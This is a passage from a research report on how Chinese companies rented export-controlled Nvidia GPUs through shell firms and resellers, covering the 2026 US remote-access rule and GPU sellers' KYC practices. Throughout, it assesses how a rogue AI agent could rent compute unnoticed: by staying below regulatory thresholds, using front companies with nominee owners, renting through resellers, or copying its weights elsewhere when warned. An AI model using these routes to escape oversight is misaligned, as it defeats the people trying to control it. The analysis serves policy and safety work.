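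Alibaba rented chips in Malaysia from Megaspeed through a Singaporean shell company, according to The Next Web's account of documents that Bloomberg reviewed. The shell belongs to a Cayman Islands company that Alibaba ultimately owns. Neither Alibaba nor Megaspeed commented to Bloomberg. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a later New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026), from the minor outlet Radar Digital, mentions billion-dollar prepayments linked to computing rentals.

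The shell was probably Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary that the United States put on the Entity List together with Megaspeed in November 2026. Alibaba calls the listing erroneous and says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). This denies smuggling but leaves open whether Apex rented chips where they were already installed.

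Megaspeed started as an overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, and became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia within about three years, according to Tom's Hardware. Like Indosat, it bought servers from Aivres. An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office summarised suspicious findings, including near-empty offices in Singapore and Malaysia and a Malaysian data centre where US officials found chips still in their boxes. A former US official quoted in World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* saw "many red flags".

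The evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips is weaker than the evidence that it rented them out. Thairath reports that Bloomberg found the company had imported more chips than its data centres seemed able to hold, but found no clear proof of transfers to China. Megaspeed denied any illegal deliveries. Nvidia said it had inspected the sites several times and accounted for every chip, though it was not a neutral inspector. Tang reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) notes that the Entity List decision rests on a risk of diversion and is not a criminal conviction. Singapore is still investigating.

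### Renting under a pseudonym

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal described a more anonymous way of renting, in an article that Law in Action's *US-China Locked in Perpetual Cat and Mouse Game* quotes at length. Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for more than 300 servers with H100 chips, which his company installed in a data centre in Brisbane in June 2024. Three weeks later, a company in Beijing was using them.

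Aw and others used platforms on which buyer and seller agree to a smart contract, a set of terms recorded in a public digital ledger. Each party appears only as a string of letters and numbers, and the buyer pays in cryptocurrency. Aw said that even he might not know who the buyer was. He and others also said that Chinese AI companies often bought through subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere, which further hid their identities.

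Aw may have known more about his customer than he said. He, or someone close to the deal, told a reporter that the customer was in Beijing. *China Gains Secret Access To Nvdia Microchips By Renting Computers* (Shedlock, 2024) reports that Aw was also raising money for a Blackwell cluster for another Singapore company, which he knew had a Chinese parent. "Legally speaking, they are Singapore companies," he said. Brokers in this trade have good reason to say they might not know their customers, even though they have just as much reason to check whether those customers can pay.

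The case in the same report that matters more for a rogue agent is io.net, a pooled network with more than 40,000 chips. io.net stated in its user guide that it imposed no know-your-customer checks, the steps a seller takes to establish who a customer is. It advertised that users could therefore have a cluster running in less than 90 seconds. By its own description, io.net in 2024 did not ask for the renter's name, which Vast.ai does have.

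This was advertising, however, and the Journal's report does not show anyone using io.net to run a large model unnoticed. Most of the chips may also have been scattered among small owners. A large model needs several GPUs with fast connections between them, so whether a pooled network can run one depends on how many complete servers it has, which can't be worked out from the figure of 40,000 chips.

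### Hidden from whom?

| User | Name on the contract | Did the company running the chips know the user? | Who was in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | INF Tech | Yes | The public, and possibly Nvidia |
| Tencent, as reported | NowNaw Japan | Yes | Datasection's shareholders and the public |
| Alibaba | A Singaporean shell company | Almost certainly | The public, for a time US officials, and possibly the landlord |
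| A company in Beijing | Possibly only a string of letters and numbers | At least in part | Possibly the owner of the servers |

Datasection's own notice shows that it knows who its customer for the Osaka and Sydney chips is, whether or not that customer is Tencent. In the notice, Datasection mentions discussions with the customer about fees and the design of its network and security, and explains that it is withholding the name at the customer's request.

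Datasection paid $272 million for the 5,000 chips in Osaka, or about $54,000 each, so NowNaw's entire capital would have bought only one. It is implausible that Datasection spent that much on the word of such a small company without knowing who would ultimately pay. Indosat and Aolani probably knew their final customers too, because they were buying hardware to suit a particular tenant.

The evidence about Alibaba is less direct. Speedmatrix reportedly ran the chips on Alibaba's behalf, and it could hardly have done so without knowing who it was working for. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that Apex's registered address is in a building that Alibaba and its shopping unit Lazada lease. Alibaba would probably have chosen a different address if it had wanted to deceive its supplier. According to Benzinga, the short seller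 Culper Research alleges that Alibaba secretly financed Megaspeed through shell companies. If so, the supplier was more likely an accomplice than a victim of deception, but Culper stood to gain from the accusation.

In the three corporate cases, the company in charge of the machines knew or almost certainly knew its customer. The intermediaries kept the customer's name from the press, investors and sometimes regulators. These cases show that a chain of companies can obscure who owns or uses a cluster, but not that a party unknown to everyone in the chain can rent one. Only the 2024 broker case even partly supports the first of the five conditions taken from criminal hosting, which is that the upstream provider does not know the end customer.

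Unlike Tencent, an agent renting a single server would need little credit. It could pay for a week in advance, so the seller would have no need to check its credit. The financial pressure that led Datasection to learn its customer's identity is therefore much weaker in small rentals. Small sellers that do identify their customers do so because a law or their own policy requires it.

A front company might help a rogue agent look like an ordinary customer. The Chinese buyers had no trouble forming fronts, but theirs were backed by real corporations with money, lawyers and staff who could travel. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data for use on Nvidia servers there, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). An agent would have to recruit people for such errands, and any of them could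 expose it.

The more worrying part of the Megaspeed case is how slowly enforcement moved. The US investigation began in 2024, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list. That stopped new deliveries but didn't affect the chips already in place. More than a year later, in August 2026, The Next Web still described Alibaba as accessing Nvidia chips through Megaspeed. By then, the Commerce Department had only just begun to list the countries where Chinese companies rent chips remotely.

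Part of this delay arose because officials were looking for smuggled chips, and renting other chips was legal. That wouldn't protect a rogue agent. The companies closest to the hardware could have acted faster. Datasection reserved the right to cancel if US or Chinese rules tightened, and Ishihara thought that replacing its main customer might, at worst, stop operations for about a week. Bain Capital's data-centre unit did remove Megaspeed as a tenant, according to Tom's Hardware. So the slow response seems to have depended on operators being content with their customers. A rogue agent would benefit from a similar delay only if it found an operator that was willing to keep it or didn't realise what it was.

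### Unnamed sources and large deals

The best evidence in these cases comes from Datasection's filings, which confirm the go-between, the chips and the sums, but not Tencent's name. To identify Tencent, the Financial Times relied on people familiar with the matter and Barron's on one person who had learned of the connection through business, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. The two newspapers may have spoken to the same person. Bloomberg based its account of Alibaba's shell company on documents, which are better evidence, although outsiders can't inspect them.

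The other cases depend heavily on the Wall Street Journal, which is the original source on INF Tech, ByteDance, the hard drives and the 2024 brokers. The many articles that repeat its reports add no independent confirmation. In their published replies to the Journal's questions, INF Tech and Indosat defended the arrangement and did not dispute that it existed. Aw spoke under his own name, but he was looking for investors, so he had something to gain from making the business sound profitable and lawful.

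The bias towards large deals is a bigger problem. The smallest deal with a known chip count is INF Tech's, at 2,304 chips, the equivalent of 288 ordinary eight-GPU servers. Aw's cluster was about the same size. Deals this large leave traces, because listed companies must announce them, customs officers record the imports, and dozens of people work on the contracts. Filings don't record someone renting one server for a week, and newspapers have no interest in reporting it.

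Journalists can also report only the concealment that failed. If some buyers hid successfully even from the owners of the chips, they would be missing from these cases. That operators knew their customers in the reported deals is therefore weak evidence about unreported ones. To find out what happens in small rentals, someone would have to obtain a GPU reseller's customer database, as Dutch police did with MaxiDed's, or try to rent a server as an invented customer.

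## What happened when the United States restricted remote access

In November 2026 the US government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting American AI chips in other countries. It issued a rule on remote access and, a week later, blacklisted Megaspeed and six other firms. Chip sellers, a large data-centre landlord and the Malaysian government all reacted within days. The episode is a rough test of how fast outsiders can pressure a chain of companies into removing a particular kind of customer, though it was an easy test because everybody knew who the customers were.

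### Why renting was legal before

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, concluded in January 2009 that those controls did not cover selling computing capacity through the cloud. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Wiley, explains the reasoning. An export took place when hardware left the country or when someone abroad could download software. Letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not an export if they couldn't download it and got no code or licence key. The bureau confirmed this view in 2014, well before the United States began to restrict AI chips. A data centre could therefore rent chips to a company that had no right to buy them.

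In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the export-control statute to remote use of controlled hardware. The bill does not seem to have become law. Wiley's account of the legal position before November mentions only the bureau's opinions, and in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, credits the new rule with closing the gap.

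The government instead used its existing powers over hardware. According to Wiley, the new rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without overturning it. Renting out a server is still not an export in itself, but whether a company may sell or keep using a chip now depends partly on who rents it.

### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect at once, on 19 November, and the public comments afterwards. The deadline for comments is 19 January 2027. (The text refers to AI as "super intelligence", as a recent executive order requires.)

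The main provision applies to anyone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a country. They need a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chip will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (including China and Hong Kong). The bureau decides each application case by case.

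The restriction applies regardless of where the data centre is, so it covers Datasection's site in Osaka, which reportedly serves Tencent, just as it would cover a site in Malaysia. It also classifies customers by their ultimate parent, which prevents evasion through the simplest kind of shell company. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, counts as Chinese because Alibaba owns it.

The rule also covers chips that a data centre already has. Suppose a neocloud in Johor bought 2,000 H100s for a Malaysian bank, but the bank leaves and a company from Shanghai takes over the whole cluster. The neocloud now needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's note, points out that the licence requirement applies even if the company that has the chips took no part in the original sale.

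Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The penalty the bureau names for this group is therefore losing access to new chips, which would not stop them from running the chips they already have.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A supplier who ignored Megaspeed's near-empty offices could hardly claim ignorance. But a supplier who made reasonable checks and was fooled by a convincing front company probably had no knowledge in this sense.

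The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos on a social network. This exemption would be hard to police, because a provider that can't see its customers' code would often have to take their word for what its chips are doing.

A separate provision now requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of smuggling. The rule applies whoever is going to use the chips, but companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). It will limit how much new hardware reaches these countries, but it does not directly affect somebody who rents a server that is already there.

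### What the rule means for resellers

The bureau's summary of the rule refers to "direct or indirect access" but does not mention resellers. The most natural reading is that renting through a middleman counts as indirect access. If a neocloud rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, knowing that the reseller passes them all on to a company in Beijing, the neocloud is giving that company indirect access.

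A neocloud would have difficulty finding out who rents from a reseller. The rule requires "robust due diligence" from data centres, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters, and a reseller that owns no hardware and runs no data centre doesn't seem to be any of these. The neocloud has to investigate its own customer, including who owns or controls it, but when capacity is resold, that customer is the reseller. A reseller owned by two Singaporeans passes this check no matter who rents from it.

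A careful neocloud will therefore ask the reseller about its customers and require it by contract to answer. This is better than before November, when many neoclouds had no legal reason to ask. But the neocloud still depends on the reseller's honesty and on how well the reseller knows its customers.

### The threshold in chips

The rule applies only above a certain amount of computing power, which the bureau measures in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

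The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them, or 95 servers with eight chips each, to reach the threshold. One such server has a TPP of about 127,000, which is 1% of the threshold. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it takes about 330 of those, or 42 servers.

All the reported rentals with a known chip count were well above this level.

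| Rental | Chips | Total TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary server | 8 H100s | 127,000 | 1% |
| Derek Aw's cluster in Brisbane | At least 2,400 H100s | 38 million | 3 times |
| INF Tech in Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwell chips | At least 83 million | 7 times |
| Tencent in Osaka, as reported | 5,000 B200s | 180 million | 15 times |
| ByteDance in Malaysia, as planned | 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 times |

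The bureau has set a higher limit before. In the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which nobody enforced, it treated shipments of up to 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year to one recipient as too small to be a significant security risk, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. The older limit applied to purchases and the new one applies to access, but officials set both with companies that train large models in mind.

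A company could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its rental between several sites, so the rule counts the combined computing power of "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities connected to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. This clearly covers one operator with three connected buildings. It is less clear whether it covers a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated neoclouds and connects them with its own software. None of the five could see the other rentals, so none would have an obvious reason to apply for a licence.

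The bureau also leaves unclear whose computing power counts towards the total, since it writes in one place of access for "an entity" and in another of access for "companies". A Chinese tenant with one server matters to an operator already close to the limit if all Chinese customers at a site are added together, but not if each customer counts separately. Morrison Foerster advises clients with several sites to consider serving Chinese customers from separate facilities, which suggests its lawyers take the stricter reading seriously.

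A rogue AI agent would fall outside the main provision for two reasons, either of which would be enough. A single rented server would put it at 1% of the threshold, and it would have no headquarters or parent company. If it used a front, that could be a company in Delaware or Estonia whose registered owner is a local person paid to take the role. Such a company could rent 10,000 chips without a licence under this provision because it has no parent in China. An agent using a front with a Chinese parent could still rent 94 servers full of H100s, at least if no other Chinese customer's chips counted towards the same total.

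The rule does not put any general duty on GPU sellers to know who their small customers are. This is not a flaw, because the bureau's aim is to keep Chinese companies from training and running advanced models that could support military or intelligence work.

### How companies and governments reacted

Stan reports that Nvidia had already said it would not sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. Under Nvidia's own limit, a neocloud with 10,000 chips could still rent out 5,000 of them to ByteDance.

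CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that after the rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia chips told neoclouds they would not supply chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. If the report is accurate, the sellers' condition is stricter than the law, which would allow a Chinese customer a few hundred chips. A total ban is probably easier for a seller to defend, because the seller can't count how many chips a neocloud's Chinese customers are using and risks its own business if the count is wrong.

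On Monday, 23 November, the bureau blacklisted seven companies by filing a notice that put them on the Entity List. Tan names them as Megaspeed, its subsidiaries in Indonesia and Thailand, Apex and Swiftdata in Singapore, and Speedmatrix and MSFusion in Malaysia. The listing restricts new deliveries, but it does not require anyone to evict a listed company or switch off the servers it already has.

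On Tuesday the Malaysian trade ministry announced that the country's investment authority would write to every data-centre operator. The ministry's statement, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, advises operators, but does not order them, to avoid hosting the seven companies, leasing them space or providing them with services. Malaysia has only 55 data centres in operation, so the government could easily contact all the operators. It could not do the same for resellers, because they don't need a building and may be abroad.

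The ministry also had to clear up confusion about names. It said that only two of the listed companies were Malaysian and that, according to the investment authority's records, the Indonesian subsidiary was neither an operator nor a tenant in Malaysia. The confusion was minor, but it arose even though officials had exact company names to check.

The landlord DayOne began calling its lenders on the same Tuesday to say it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, according to *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Free Malaysia Today. DayOne said it would formally end the relationship within 90 days. Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts from DayOne in Malaysia. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 18 megawatts could power roughly 1,800 of them, or about 19 times the threshold.

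DayOne's motives were largely financial. *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reports that the company had put a multibillion-dollar US share offering on hold, and that it would have to remove every link to Megaspeed to win investors back. American banks had earlier applied similar pressure to Bridge Data Centres, tightening the wording of their loans for its Malaysian site when it removed Megaspeed from the buildings in February 2026. All the details about DayOne come from unnamed sources, and the company did not respond to a request for comment.

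The Malaysian group YTL is reportedly another of Speedmatrix's landlords. Two days before the blacklisting, YTL Power denied helping China obtain Nvidia chips and said the new restrictions did not affect its data centres, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

Stan reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres whose Chinese customers could no longer rent them. Data centres in Asia began seeking American buyers. These sales probably contributed to the 7% fall in B300 rents, although startups with surplus servers were also adding to supply around the same time.

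### Objections

Because the comment period is still open, most formal objections from industry are yet to come. Morrison Foerster expects companies to dispute the threshold and how operators must add up linked sites. It also expects them to dispute several claims the bureau makes, in explaining the rule, about the legal status of older data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. The firm calls these claims "contestable". Companies that rented to Chinese customers after their lawyers advised them that this was legal would not want the bureau to conclude in hindsight that they should have had a licence.

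The rule's origin has also drawn criticism. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it hadn't written. This may help to explain why lawyers are still unsure about some details, though it is little evidence of whether the rule is good policy.

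In Malaysia, the worry is about investment. The country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes investors and lenders who are now reconsidering projects that depend on Chinese customers. The exemption for American companies also puts local neoclouds at a disadvantage, because their American competitors can bring in chips without waiting for a licence.

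Stan notes that China has threatened countermeasures. Retaliation could make other governments more reluctant to help with enforcement. But the Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

### Large tenants and small ones

The chip sellers and DayOne each decided within about a week of the rule or the blacklisting, and neither had to look inside a server. The sellers could threaten to withhold the next delivery, and DayOne could end a lease. Both had strong reasons to act, because the sellers feared losing their own access to chips and DayOne needed its banks and future shareholders. This is fairly good evidence that companies dealing with a large, well-known tenant respond quickly to pressure from those they depend on.

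Removing the tenant takes much longer. The US investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, but Speedmatrix may keep its space at DayOne until late February 2027. Bridge evicted Megaspeed in February 2026, but that did not shut the company out of the Malaysian market. DayOne followed nine months later, and only after the company was on an official blacklist.

These delays are a poor guide to what would happen to a rogue agent. Ninety days is normal notice for a commercial lease on 18 megawatts, but a provider who discovered a rogue agent on one of its servers could switch it off the same afternoon. However, an agent would need far less warning than Speedmatrix has had, because it would have to copy only a terabyte or so of weights and find one new server, while Speedmatrix has to find somewhere else to put what may be thousands of chips.

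Megaspeed also received exceptional attention. It was at the centre of a scandal in which Nvidia's chief executive briefly lost his job, and newspapers covered it for weeks. A provider that gets an ordinary complaint about an unknown customer with one server has no bank or share offering to worry about.

The reaction therefore leaves open the most important question, which is whether anyone can find a user hiding behind a reseller. Nobody had to do that in November. A neocloud can promise its chip supplier that it has no Chinese customers, then rent a hundred servers to a reseller without asking who will use them. The supplier would find out only if somebody told it. If journalists or officials find Chinese companies still renting through intermediaries after 17 February, it may become clearer how common this is. Learning how small those rentals are would be especially informative.

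As a side effect, the sellers' total ban might lead cautious neoclouds to ask all their customers, however small, who owns them. The rule gives a neocloud little reason to investigate a customer with a single server, but under the ban a neocloud could lose its supply of chips for renting even one server to a Chinese company. If neoclouds did ask, an agent would need an owner to name, which usually means finding a person willing to be named. The ban also shows that chip sellers can impose conditions on many neoclouds at once, and much faster than a legislature could. In principle, they could demand proper identity checks in the same way.

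So far, sellers have only been reported to care whether a customer is Chinese. A front company with an American owner and money in the bank would easily pass that check. It might even be more welcome than before, because data centres that lost their Chinese tenants are now looking for such customers.

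## What GPU sellers ask of their customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) pointed out that US law did not require cloud companies to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. The November 2026 rule gives data centres a reason to investigate large tenants that may be Chinese. Sellers still mostly decide what to ask a customer who wants a single GPU server. Their questions matter because sign-up is the only check before a rogue AI agent has any hardware.

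### An email address and a way to pay

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, last updated its customer agreement in June 2026. To open an account, a customer needs a valid email address and form of payment, and must be legally able to sign a contract, which an AI agent is not. The clause on accounts doesn't mention a passport or a company registration number, though AWS may ask for more in practice.

In its service terms, AWS also requires customers to give accurate information when they register and when they request higher usage limits. New customers who want more machines than their limit allows must therefore apply, which gives AWS a second chance to question them.

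CoreWeave is one of the largest neoclouds. Its *Terms of Service*, last modified in June 2022, require customers to declare that they are not in a country under US sanctions, such as Iran or North Korea, and not on a US list of prohibited parties. Customers must also keep accurate billing details on file. CoreWeave charges monthly invoices under $20,000 to a credit card and requires a bank transfer for anything larger.

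The $20,000 limit may identify customers better than their own declarations do. Banks generally have to find out who owns a business before they open an account for it, so a customer who pays by transfer has usually passed a bank's checks. At the spring 2026 rate of $2.35 per GPU-hour, a server with eight H100s costs about $13,500 a month, which could go on a card. Two such servers would need a bank transfer. (If CoreWeave's own hourly price is much higher, one might be enough.)

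| | AWS | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the main terms | June 2026 | June 2022 |
| Needed for an account | Valid email address and form of payment | Accurate billing details; declarations about age or authority to sign, and about sanctions |
| Payment | Any method AWS supports, billed monthly or more often if it suspects fraud | Card for invoices under $20,000, bank transfer above that |
| Limits on use | Yes, and customers can ask for an increase | Yes, the terms mention quotas |
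| Resale | Forbidden, with exceptions for some reservations and authorised resellers | Forbidden, except by authorised resellers |

These are standard terms, but large customers negotiate their own contracts. Egan and Heim suspect that sellers already check anyone who spends tens of millions of dollars, if only to be sure of getting paid.

Marketplaces and pooled networks vary more. SF Compute has an account for each buyer and Vast.ai has each renter's name, while io.net advertised in 2024 that it did no know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

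Most of these requirements help the seller get paid. They can stop a customer with a stolen card or no money, but they are not designed to check whether a person is behind the account. An agent with money and a working card in somebody's name might look like a good customer. It would be breaking AWS's terms from the start, but AWS would have to discover this before it could act.

If CoreWeave cancels a prepaid reservation because the customer broke the rules, it charges its on-demand rate for the time already used and refunds the rest. MaxiDed's customers got no such refund. A refund makes losing a GPU server less costly for a customer who can still receive the money.

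### Who may rent capacity on

AWS's customer agreement forbids customers to resell its services. In July 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, AWS added a specific ban on reselling On-Demand Capacity Reservations, which hold machines for a customer's use. AWS may cancel the purchase or shut down the machines even if it only suspects resale. It may have added the ban because people were reselling scarce capacity, but the change could also be a routine clarification.

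The same terms forbid buying Capacity Blocks, AWS's reservations for machine learning, through a third party. They allow a customer to sell a Reserved Instance, a longer commitment, on AWS's own marketplace. The reservation must have more than a month left, and a seller who paid the upfront charge by card must wait 30 days before selling. The delay probably gives a cardholder time to notice a fraudulent payment. AWS can see these sales, as SF Compute can on its exchange.

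AWS also has authorised resellers. Under the terms of its partner programme, joining the programme is not enough to become one. Separate AWS terms, which a Dutch reseller has published, apply to the resellers' customers. These customers may get access through keys that the reseller supplies, so AWS may not have opened an account for them. But they accept AWS's conditions directly, and AWS can suspend them if they break those conditions or endanger others. This is one way a large provider can keep its power to stop a user when another company handles the sale.

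CoreWeave relies more on its resellers. Ordinary customers may not rent out or transfer their rights, and users on a free trial may not give anyone else access, according to the CoreWeave trial terms. When CoreWeave authorises a reseller, its standard terms treat the reseller as the customer. The reseller is then responsible for what its own customers do, but these terms do not require it to tell CoreWeave who they are.

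A ban on resale lets a provider act against a reseller only once it discovers the resale. MaxiDed's merchants mostly had no reseller agreement, and some GPU renters sublet privately. An honest company would probably obey a ban and look for a supplier that permits resale, but a merchant who already sells permission for abuse has less reason to comply.

### What sellers ask in practice

In 2021, the Commerce Department asked cloud companies and others how providers identify their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) summarises the 21 comments the department received. Providers collected no standard set of information before opening an account, but they normally required an email address and a payment method. AWS still asked for both in its 2026 agreement. The comments covered cloud services in general, though, and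 a company renting out a $250,000 server may be more careful.

In an online forum discussion about how hard it would be to stop rogue AI agents from renting hardware, one commenter wrote that the week before they had rented three servers with eight H100s each "without any KYC". If this is accurate, at least one seller rented out advanced chips without what the commenter considered an identity check.

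The comment doesn't name the seller or describe the sign-up. The commenter may have paid with a card that a bank had issued after its own checks, and the seller may have known the commenter's employer. One successful rental also doesn't show how many sellers skip checks, because people who know of a lax seller tend to go there. It would be unsurprising even if only one in twenty sellers skipped them.

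Still, an agent needs only one seller that accepts it, so a few lax companies could matter even if most were strict. The comment is weak evidence that such companies exist. It is even weaker evidence that an agent could use them, because the buyer was a human with a bank account and a work history.

In 2016, Alrwais and colleagues found that two hosting companies would accept an invented person after little more than a phone check. Their experiment is better evidence of what a false customer can do, but it concerned ordinary servers and is ten years old. A repeat with GPUs would have to cover many sellers. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) rated 84 GPU clouds and surveyed more than 140 customers for SemiAnalysis' ranking of the industry. Researchers working on a similar scale could record which documents each seller requests and whether it verifies them, then report the percentage of sellers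 that do each instead of relying on an anecdote. They would also need to include small resellers, which a ranking weighted towards the largest companies can easily leave out.

### Why a threshold for training misses small tenants

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require companies that sell computing power for AI to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. They took the idea from the laws that make banks identify their customers and report suspicious activity. They were mainly concerned about frontier AI, the most capable models, and the dangers it might bring.

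The checks would apply once a customer's total use reached a threshold, measured in computing operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting with the amount used to train models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached at the time. Providers already count chip-hours for billing and can convert them into operations without looking at a customer's code. They would receive warnings as a customer approached the threshold, for example at 50% and 80%, and would cut off access once the customer reached it, unless the customer had passed the checks.

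A customer above the threshold would have to give its company name, proof of incorporation, registered address and directors. It would also have to name its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it or own at least 25% of it, and give their dates of birth, home addresses and government identification numbers. The provider would check this information against official registries, ask about the purpose of the rental and keep watching for use that didn't fit the stated purpose.

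The list of possible requirements also includes "investigating details of sublessors of the compute" where relevant. Strictly, a sublessor is a tenant who rents capacity to someone else, so the literal requirement is to check resellers. Egan and Heim may also have meant the resellers' customers. A check that covered only resellers would not reach a hidden agent renting from one.

In a footnote, Egan and Heim give an early statement of the concern that rogue AI agents could rent their own GPUs. They imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power, for instance to copy itself, and they want measures to ensure that whoever gains access is a legitimate legal entity. They don't explain there how the scheme would catch an agent that stays below the threshold.

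Such an agent would have little trouble staying below the threshold. GPT-4's training is usually estimated at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A server with eight H100s performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at peak speed on 8-bit numbers, so it would take about 40 years to reach that total. The first warning, at 50%, would come after 20 years. A server that answers an agent's requests runs well below peak speed and would take even longer.

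The government would have to lower the threshold almost 500-fold to catch one such server within its first month. The scheme would then cover nearly everyone who rents a full GPU server for a month. Egan and Heim wanted to avoid such broad coverage because they argue that monitoring every AI model would produce too much information to be useful and burden companies that pose little risk. They also exclude inference from the scheme, though they suggest governments might regulate it later.

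Egan and Heim's threshold suits their aim of singling out the developers of frontier models, because they expected most customers to be either far below it or far above it. An agent on one server would be far below. They also suggest combining their scheme with "light touch" KYC for all cloud customers, under an executive order that President Trump had signed in January 2021. Only that lighter check could cover an agent on a single server.

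### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to put the 2021 order into effect. It would have required American providers of infrastructure as a service (rented servers and storage on which customers run their own software) to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little computing power those customers rented. A separate part would have required providers to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

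The Bureau of Industry and Security described two of the conditions that made resold servers a shelter for criminals. It explained that criminals and spies could quickly move to a new server after an attack, and that they could rent through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were, so investigators could not get a name from the reseller.

The proposal covered resellers unusually well. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Cloud Services Compliance*, a law firm's summary, it defined a foreign reseller as a foreign person who opens an account to provide the service "in whole or in part, to a third party". Providers would have had to make such resellers verify their own foreign customers. For company accounts, they would also have had to check the beneficial owners, again with a 25% ownership test.

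Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), another law firm's note, explains that providers would have had to record every customer's identity but verify only the foreign ones. A Singaporean reseller of an American neocloud's servers would therefore have had to check a Malaysian customer, but a Malaysian neocloud selling its own capacity would have been outside the rule. The American neocloud would not have had to verify a customer that it had good reason to consider American. An agent using an American front company could therefore have escaped verification, though the provider would have had a recorded identity to give the police.

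The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it as not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, from the identity-verification company VOVE ID, still treated the final rule as pending in 2026. VOVE ID sells such checks and has an interest in making them sound inevitable, so it would have had good reason to mention a final rule if one had been published.

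The reseller provision also lost much of its legal basis. The bureau had based it, and the requirement to report AI training, on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump's 2021 order still called for checks on foreign customers, including those who sublease, so a later version could perhaps have kept some duty to check who a reseller's customers are.

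### The case against checking everyone

Many comments from industry and civil-liberties groups in the 2024 consultation were hostile to the proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, said it had "fatal flaws" and expected it to harm national security, businesses and users. The objections were to identity checks across the whole cloud industry, and some of them are weaker against checks that cover only GPU servers.

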